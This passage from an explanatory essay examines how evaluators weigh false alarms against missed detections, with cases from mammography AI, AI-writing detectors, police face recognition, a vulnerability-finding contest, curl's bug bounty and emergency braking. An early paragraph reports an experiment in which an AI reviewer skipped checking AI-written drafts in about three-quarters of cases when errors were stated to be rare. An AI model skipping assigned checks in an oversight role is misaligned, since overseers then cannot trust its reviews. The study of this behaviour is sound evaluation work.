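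A company that plants only fraud cases could therefore get an encouraging result while its reviewers are no better at recognising requests for help with weapons. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted cases probably make detection look better than it is. Planted cases are also not always the best use of reviewers' time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having a second person check each mammogram.

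AI reviewers can also skip checks when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review drafts that another AI had written. The instructions put the time lost at three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the stated rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in about three-quarters of cases.

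Given those times, it made sense to skip the full check but still do a single lookup. The lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, so at a 2% error rate it would save an average of 3.8 minutes and take three. Skipping it would lose only 0.8 minutes on average, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. But it suggests that evaluators would still need to measure *a* if AI reviewers replaced human ones.

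### Mammography: the pair under test

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on how well a classifier and its human reviewers perform together, because researchers can count the cancers radiologists find, the healthy women they recall for more tests, and the cancers that appear later.

Older programs for computer-aided detection marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which the software marked at least one spot in 73 of 89 women without cancer, a false-alarm rate of 82%. When 19 radiologists used the software, they identified cancer in 42% of their readings of women with cancer, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy cases, up from 17%. The software would look useless if judged only by its own rates, which don't measure the radiologists'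 improvement in finding cancer. The cancers in this test were unusually hard to see, since screening had missed all of them the first time.

In routine practice, the older software did worse. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covers 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced the software during that time. NEJM Clinician reports that the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% after the software was introduced, or 3,000 more false alarms per 100,000 healthy women, and precision fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. According to Contemporary OB/GYN, biopsies increased by about a fifth, but the cancer detection rate did not change.

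The facilities chose whether to adopt the software, so other differences between them may have affected the results. A later study of 323,973 women, summarised in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, found almost the same false-alarm rate with the software (8.4%) as without it (8.6%). It still found no benefit, with detection rates of 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it.

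The newest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of modern AI in Sweden. It assigned 105,915 women either to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on missed cancers. The detection and workload figures in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

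| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the closest available count of misses. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase them by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the margin of error ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, so ecancer overstates the result when it reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

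The higher detection rate also doesn't show how many interval cancers were prevented. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found a total of about 8.0 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the detection rate without preventing an interval cancer. The European position paper describes most of the extra detections as beneficial, because the tumours were mainly small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

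MASAI is strong evidence that a monitor can cut reviewers' work by almost half without causing more false alarms or many more misses. It doesn't show how much of this came from the AI's accuracy and how much from the way radiologists used it. The older software added marks to readings radiologists were already doing, whereas MASAI used the AI to decide which mammograms were worth a second reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports similar areas under the ROC curve for several AI models, about 0.92 to 0.93, and suggests that the remaining challenge may be how best to combine them with radiologists.

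### Do people respond better to fewer alerts?

If false alarms lower the response to correct alerts, removing some of them should raise it. A small increase could make up for the correct alerts lost in the process. Suppose monitor B is the same classifier as A with a lower threshold, and the company raises B's threshold to match A's. The company loses nine correct alerts a day, but reviewers will act on more correct alerts in total if they act on more than 44% of those that remain, up from 40%.

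There is little evidence on this. Neither Anthropic's cut in permission prompts nor the proposal to suppress drug-allergy alerts included a measure of how people responded to the remaining alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day about unusual health data abandoned the system and went back to looking through the data by intuition, guided by things such as the news. This shows that too many alerts can lead people to stop using a system, but not how much the number would have to fall for them to return.

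A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning reviewers to a full or a reduced stream of alerts and planting the same cases in both. The researchers should compare responses to alerts that appear in both streams, and count the harmful cases among the removed alerts. Comparing overall acceptance rates would be misleading. If reviewers accept 10 of every 100 alerts and the company removes 50 they always dismissed, the rate doubles even if nobody pays more attention.

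The choice of which alerts to remove also matters. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* warns that tuning alerts to match users' expectations often leaves only the kinds of anomaly they already know about. Reviewers might respond very well to such a system even though it fails to flag new kinds of harm.

### Can a joint score compare monitors?

Critics can object that a joint score measures the reviewers as much as the monitor. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* provides good evidence for this. All 19 radiologists used the same software on the same mammograms. Detection improved for 17 of them, with relative gains of 11% to 88%, and recalls rose for all 19, with relative increases of 5% to 94%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists attention, motivation and training as factors that affect what human overseers detect. A vendor whose product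 went to well-trained reviewers could get a better joint score than a rival with a better monitor.

The objection holds for comparisons between different workplaces. The false-alarm rates of 12.8% in Fenton's study and 1.5% in MASAI don't show that the newer software raises fewer false alarms, because the radiologists in Fenton's study already had a rate of 9.8% without any software. But the objection doesn't rule out comparing two monitors with the same staff. If the company randomly assigns its reviewers to monitor A or monitor B, differences in skill should average out, and the result will show which monitor works better with those reviewers.

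Evaluators can avoid much of the problem by reporting the monitor's own rates, *d* and *f*, alongside the joint ones. Developers need these rates to improve the classifier, and another company can combine them with how often its own staff act on alerts. But the company shouldn't assume that a response probability it measured with one monitor will hold for another. In the running example, the same people act on 90% of A's correct alerts and 40% of B's. If the company measured 90% with A and applied it to B, it would expect 89 catches a day from B and get about 40. It therefore has to measure how its staff respond to B at the number and mix of alerts that B will produce.

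## How the weight on a false alarm differs between settings

A false alarm may take two minutes of a nurse's time or bring a misconduct charge against an honest student, so hospitals and universities have good reason to weigh it differently. The table compares six settings by what an alert triggers, who bears the consequences of a false one, who decides how much it counts, and whether the evaluation caps false alarms, assigns them a penalty, or sets a test that a product must pass.

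| Setting | What an alert triggers | Who bears a false one | Who sets the weight | How it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk models | A check, a test or a treatment | The patient, and the staff who check | Doctors, hospitals or researchers | Price, through the lowest risk worth acting on |
| AI-writing detection | Suspicion, and perhaps a misconduct case | The honest writer | The vendor, and the school or journal | Cap, often 1% or 5% of human texts |
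| Live face recognition | An officer's judgement, and perhaps a stop | The passer-by | The police force | A rate per face that the force considers acceptable |
| Software vulnerability finding | Scoring in a contest, an investigation elsewhere | The contestant in a contest, the maintainers elsewhere | Contest organisers, or whoever sends the report | Price in a contest, often nothing elsewhere |
| Automatic emergency braking | The car brakes | The people in the car and behind it | The regulator and the carmaker | Test to pass |
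| Misuse filters on language models | Anything from a log entry to a ban | The user, and any reviewers | The AI company | Cap for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, price for Google DeepMind's probes |

### Clinical risk models

Net benefit weighs false alarms using the lowest risk at which a doctor would act, which depends on what acting involves. The doctor described earlier, who would do a prostate biopsy at a risk of 10%, might order a cheap blood test at 1% but recommend an operation only at a risk far above 10%.

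The figures given earlier for Epic's first sepsis model show how much the response to an alert matters. They work out to about 23 catches and 169 false alarms per 1,000 hospital stays. The table gives the net benefit, in catches per 1,000 stays, of following those alerts and of acting on every patient. Ignoring the alerts has a net benefit of zero.

| Lowest risk worth acting on | Cost ratio | Follow the model's alerts | Act on every patient |
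|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 18 | 41 |
| 5% | 19 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | −33 |
| 20% | 4 | −19 | −163 |

Using the model is the best of the three policies only if the threshold lies between about 6% and 12%. If an alert leads to a two-minute check at the bedside, staff might accept 30 checks for each case found. Their threshold would then be about 3%, so checking everybody would be better. If an alert leads straight to strong antibiotics, a doctor might want the risk to be at least 20% before prescribing them, and the hospital would do better to switch the alerts off.

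This calculation keeps the model's alert threshold fixed, whereas a full decision curve would vary it with the doctor's threshold. It also makes acting on every patient look better than it is, because sepsis can begin on any day of a stay and a single check would miss many cases. Even so, the calculation shows why a hospital can't judge a risk model before deciding what staff will do when it raises an alert.

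Hospitals and researchers sometimes choose a detection rate first, instead of deciding how much a false alarm should count. Wong, Currey and colleagues fixed the detection rate of Epic's second model at 60% and accepted whatever number of false alarms followed. This is the reverse of a false-alarm budget, because it sets no limit on the nurses' workload.

Medicine has one advantage over the other settings in the table, which is that the same patient usually bears the risk of both false alarms and missed detections. But false alarms also affect other patients, because a nurse who spends the morning on them has less time for everyone else on the ward.

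### AI-writing detectors

A school or journal may treat a high score from a detector of AI-written text as grounds for an accusation, and an honest writer can rarely prove that they wrote something unaided. Many evaluators therefore cap the false-alarm rate when they judge detectors.

Evaluators can't use the same score threshold for every detector. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces results for eight detectors on RAID, a public benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector flagged none of the human-written texts and another, GLTR, flagged 99.3% of them. Raising GLTR's threshold to 0.95 cut that to 0.05%. The paper instead sets a separate threshold for each detector, so that each flags 5% of human-written texts.

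*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) caps the false alarm rate at 1% for its main results on scientific abstracts, and also reports results at 5% and 0.5%. At 1%, a journal that screened 10,000 honest abstracts would flag about 100 of them. If the journal ran several detectors and flagged any abstract that at least one of them flagged, the rate would rise, to as much as 2% with two detectors at 1% each.

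A detector can meet a cap on its average false-alarm rate and still wrongly flag one group far more often than another. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, made this problem widely known. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no mistakes on the American essays. Their average false-alarm rate on the TOEFL essays was 61%, according to Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

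The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so the comparison alone doesn't show what caused the gap. Detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and more of the American essays after they had it simplify the wording. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged also had unusually low *perplexity*, meaning that their words were easy for a language model to predict. Detectors apparently flagged plain writing by people with a limited vocabulary because it resembled machine writing. Students could therefore lower their risk of a false accusation by using AI to enrich their vocabulary.

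The detectors in that study are now several years old, and newer commercial ones do much better on ordinary human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests two of them, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, which are very unlikely to contain AI writing. Both had low false-alarm rates when only the label "AI" counted as an alert. Pangram's rate was much higher when the label "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts both counted. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion therefore can't rely on the false-alarm rate for the "AI" label alone.

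The hardest cases are now texts that a person wrote and an AI polished. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) took scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and from 2023 to 2025 and had AI edit them lightly. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited newer ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. More than 96% of AI-written rewrites escaped detection when software was used to disguise them. On these figures, an honest author who uses AI for light editing is more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises AI-written text.

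Whether a flag on AI-polished text is a false alarm depends on the institution's rules. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) considers conferences that let reviewers use AI to improve their wording but not to write the review. Under that policy, a flag on a polished review is a false alarm, and the paper concludes that the detectors it tested would flag an unacceptable share of such reviews. Under a policy that bans AI altogether, the same flag is correct. Pangram would then miss about 75% of the polished reviews because it labels them human, while GPTZero would miss about 11%. Pangram would therefore perform worse than GPTZero under a ban, even though it would raise fewer false alarms where polishing is allowed.

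### Live face recognition

Police in London use cameras to compare passing faces with a watchlist of people they want to find. After an alert, officers decide whether to stop the person. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 resulting arrests. Ten alerts were false. The force reports this as 0.0003% of faces, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. At monitor A's false-alarm rate of 0.1%, scanning the same number of faces would have produced about 3,000 false alerts.

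The figure is larger as a share of alerts, but still low. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 962 correct alerts, so at most about 1% of all alerts were false. The consequences were also limited. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke briefly to the other six. A later Metropolitan Police statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, gives 12 false alerts in a year, perhaps because it covers a different twelve months.

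A trial at London railway stations shows why it matters whether false alerts are divided by faces scanned or by total alerts. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate per face was about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the rate per alert was 100%. One alert is too few to estimate either rate well, though Bayes' rule would predict this contrast if hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras. We can't tell how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows how many walked by.

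Eight of the ten false alerts in London were on people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of an imbalance, but they can still be evidence of one, depending on what share of the people scanned were Black. If 40% were Black and false alerts occurred at random, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 1% of the time. If half were Black, that would happen about 5% of the time. The force's reply is therefore plausible only if Black people made up roughly half or more of those scanned, which outsiders could check if that share were published.

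Even if the difference is real, each person's risk could be very small. If 40% of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, their false-alert rate would have been one in 150,000, compared with one in 900,000 for everyone else. The police can fairly call that risk low, though critics can fairly reply that it is six times the risk for everyone else, and that someone who passes the cameras every day takes it hundreds of times a year.

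Counting false alerts also leaves out objections that have nothing to do with error. Big Brother Watch objects to putting millions of travellers through what it calls a digital police line-up, and that objection would stand even if the cameras never made a mistake. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (February 2026) announced a report by Garbett, a Green member, who argued that the police lacked clear legal authority and that the technology weighed disproportionately on Black and brown communities. The force has since won a court case over its use of the cameras, and its commissioner says the judgment confirms that it is acting lawfully, but a ruling on legality doesn't settle how many false alerts are acceptable for each arrest.

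### Finding software vulnerabilities

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, penalised errors in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, a correct patch earned five points and a correct verdict on a supplied bug report earned one, according to *aixcc recap* (lkmidas, 2025). Wrong ones earned nothing. Teams could also gain a bonus by linking a patch to the flaw it repaired, but they lost points if the link was wrong. An accuracy multiplier then scaled each task's score. In an early draft of the rules, this multiplier rewarded teams for making few invalid submissions, according to Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024).

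A multiplier sets the weight on a false alarm indirectly. Suppose the multiplier were the share of a team's submissions that are correct, and a team had 20 correct patches worth 100 points. A correct 21st patch would raise its score to 105, and a wrong one would cut it to about 95, so the team should submit the patch if it is at least 49% likely to be right. If one-point verdicts counted towards the same multiplier, the team should submit one only if it was at least 83% sure. Under such a rule, every wrong submission lowers the score by the same amount, so the team needs to be surer when a correct one would earn less.

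Under the organisers' definition of a correct patch, a patch that stopped a team's own attack could still count as wrong if another team's attack on the same flaw got through. A team could therefore lose accuracy even when all the evidence it had suggested that its patch worked.

Outside the contest, people who send false reports often face no penalty. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, began offering rewards for security reports in 2019 and stopped in January 2026 because they received so many worthless reports, many of them AI-written. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, who wrote that the reports took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes took a long time to disprove.

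Suppose a valid report earns 1,000 dollars and an AI can write a report for a dollar. Sending one is then profitable on average whenever its chance of being right is above 0.1%. Reports near that level of accuracy would overwhelm the maintainers, who would need about 1,000 hours to find one real flaw if they spent an hour on each report.

Stenberg first tried to keep the rewards and screen the people submitting reports. According to LWN, he asked them to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project eventually removed the reward. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

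A deposit would have kept the reward while charging senders for false reports. If senders in the example forfeited 100 dollars for each false report, they would need to be about 9% sure a report was correct before sending it. That might deter honest newcomers who can't risk the money, and somebody would have to rule on disputed reports. Blocking all AI-assisted reports would have shut out useful ones. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred that led to fixes, according to mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

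### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking applies its own brakes when its sensors detect an imminent crash. A false alarm can make the car slow sharply on an open road, where the driver behind may hit it. The US rule on these systems, known as FMVSS 127, treats false alarms as a test to pass. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes two scenarios, both in daylight at 80 km/h:

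- The car drives over a flat steel plate of the kind that road crews use to cover trenches.
- The car drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart.

In each scenario, testers drive the car both with and without pressing the brake. The car fails if its own braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's braking. A car just under that limit could lose nearly 9 km/h in a second and still pass.

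Consumer Reports wanted the limit to be zero because braking of 0.25 g is noticeable to passengers and could confuse the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the rule, replied in its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that testers struggle to distinguish very light braking from wind or engine drag. The agency also thought that braking below the limit was unlikely to cause a crash.

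NHTSA chose the two scenarios because earlier systems had trouble with them. Passing them doesn't show that false braking is rare in other situations. By the calculation given earlier for clean test results, even 300 passes over a steel plate without a false activation would show only that the rate per plate is below about 1%. Porsche suggested using the curved-road and turning tests from an international regulation. NHTSA agreed that those situations were relevant, but said a regulation can't test everything and described its own tests as a minimum level of assurance.

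NHTSA also considered making cars record every significant activation, which would have come closer to measuring a false-alarm rate on real roads. Carmakers objected, partly because someone would have to decide which activations were false. Mitsubishi said that no clear definition existed, and Volkswagen said that judging an activation would usually require camera footage that most current cars can't store. The agency kept the two tests and left data recording for possible later rules.

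Testing for misses is much more demanding. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h without the driver's help, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. These requirements can indirectly raise the false-alarm rate, because at higher speeds the system has to decide earlier, when the driver may still be about to steer around the obstacle. With hard braking of 9 metres per second squared, a car must start braking about 0.8 seconds before impact to stop from 50 km/h, and about 1.5 seconds before to stop from 100 km/h.

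The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, says the rule would make driving "unpredictable and erratic" (translated from Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). The group sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the government reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The case was still pending in November 2026.

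On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal. In 2024, the agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. If that estimate is right and the benefit grows as new cars replace old ones, a two-year delay would lead to more deaths over a long period.

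False braking is a problem on some heavy vehicles, which the rule doesn't cover. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes an open investigation into Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truckers have also reported braking set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve, neither of which resembles a steel plate or a gap between parked cars.

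### When the people who set the threshold don't pay

Someone who bears only part of the harm from false alarms has a reason to accept too many of them. Suppose that, counting everyone's losses, one miss in the running example is as bad as 500 false alarms. Monitor A is then the better choice, because B is better only if a miss is as bad as more than about 1,000 false alarms. But if the company bears all the harm from a miss and only a tenth of the harm from each false alarm, with blocked users bearing the rest, a miss is as bad for the company as 5,000 false alarms. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore choose B.

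A company may also be biased toward accepting too many misses if a miss mainly harms outsiders and a false alarm loses the company a customer. If a miss truly did 5,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, B would be the right choice. But a company that bore a tenth of the harm from misses and all of the harm from false alarms would see a ratio of 500 and choose A.

One remedy is to penalize those who cause false alarms, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. A university could compensate students it wrongly accuses, and an AI company could refund customers it wrongly blocks. This works best when someone can quickly show that an alert was false. It would be much harder with AI-writing detectors, since a wrongly accused student may never be able to prove their innocence.

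However, giving the decision to those who bear the false alarms wouldn't remove the bias. The US braking rule forbids carmakers to give most drivers an off switch, with exceptions for situations such as towing, so drivers have to put up with false braking. But a driver who could switch the system off would also be deciding for the pedestrian in front of the car. NHTSA similarly doubted that market demand would spread pedestrian braking quickly, because it protects someone outside the car.

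A separate party that has to answer for both false alarms and misses is often a better judge than either side. A regulator can play that role, although it gets much of its evidence from the companies it regulates. At a minimum, whoever sets the threshold should have to publish both error rates and what happened to the people who were flagged. The Metropolitan Police already publishes part of this, and its critics cite those figures against it.

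### When the average hides one group's burden

Suppose a university screens essays with a detector that wrongly flags 61% of honest essays by non-native writers and almost none by native speakers. If non-native writers submit 5% of the honest essays, the overall false-alarm rate is about 3%. The detector would meet a 5% cap on that rate, even though more than half of the honest non-native writers would face suspicion.

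Applying the cap to each group separately would require extra test data. The university also may not know which students are non-native writers, and asking them in order to apply a different threshold would raise objections. A single threshold strict enough to protect them would let through more AI writing by all students. If a detector's false-alarm rates differ between groups as much as those of the 2023 detectors did, it shouldn't trigger accusations at all.

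Alerts can be less reliable for one group than another even when the false-alarm rates are equal. Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in two groups of users, but one exchange in 1,000 is harmful in the first group and one in 10,000 in the second. About 47% of its alerts on the first group are correct, compared with 8% on the second. An innocent user has the same chance of an alert in either group, but a reviewer who treats all alerts alike will be wrong about the second group far more often. Raising the second group's threshold could make its alerts more reliable, but then the false-alarm rates would differ. When prevalence differs, an imperfect monitor can't equalise the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and precision (the share of alerts that are correct) all at once.

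An evaluator who compares false alarm rates across hundreds of groups will almost certainly find some that look badly treated by chance, and a handful of errors in one group proves little. Group results are more reliable, and worth reporting alongside the average, when the evaluator names the groups before the test and collects enough harmless cases from each, starting with those for whom there is already evidence of a problem.

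### Can one price cover a delay and an accusation?

Using a single ratio to weigh false alarms against each other assumes that their harms differ only in size. Suppose a company decides that wrongly banning someone for child abuse is as bad as delaying 1,000 people by a minute. A filter that delays 100,000 innocent people by a minute then counts as equally bad as one that wrongly bans 100. Many people would find this absurd, and giving each ban more weight wouldn't satisfy them, because enough short delays would still outweigh it. They may believe that no number of people who each lose only a minute has a complaint as serious as that of one person falsely accused of child abuse.

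Any threshold implies a weight on false accusations, even if nobody states one. A school that accepted no risk of a false accusation could never accuse anyone, and a platform that accepted no risk of a wrongful ban could never ban an abuser. People also accept small risks of grave harm for minor convenience. Most would drive to a shop for milk despite the tiny chance of a fatal crash. A user might similarly accept a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful ban that staff would quickly reverse, to avoid ever waiting a minute at upload.

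That argument is persuasive when everyone runs about the same risk and gets some of the benefit. It is much weaker when the false accusations fall mainly on one group, such as writers with a small vocabulary, while other people get the convenience. It also depends on mistakes being corrected quickly, but the users whom Discord wrongly banned stayed locked out even after staff had cleared them.

Operators can take this objection seriously and still weigh errors numerically. They can set a strict cap on wrongful bans and accusations, check it separately for the groups most at risk, and assign a numerical weight to delays and reviews within that limit. The cap still implies a trade-off, but it stops operators from justifying one more ruined reputation by adding up many small conveniences. They can also change what an alert triggers. A school that uses a detector's alert only to start a conversation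 about how a student wrote an essay can tolerate a false-alarm rate that would be indefensible if the alert led straight to a penalty.
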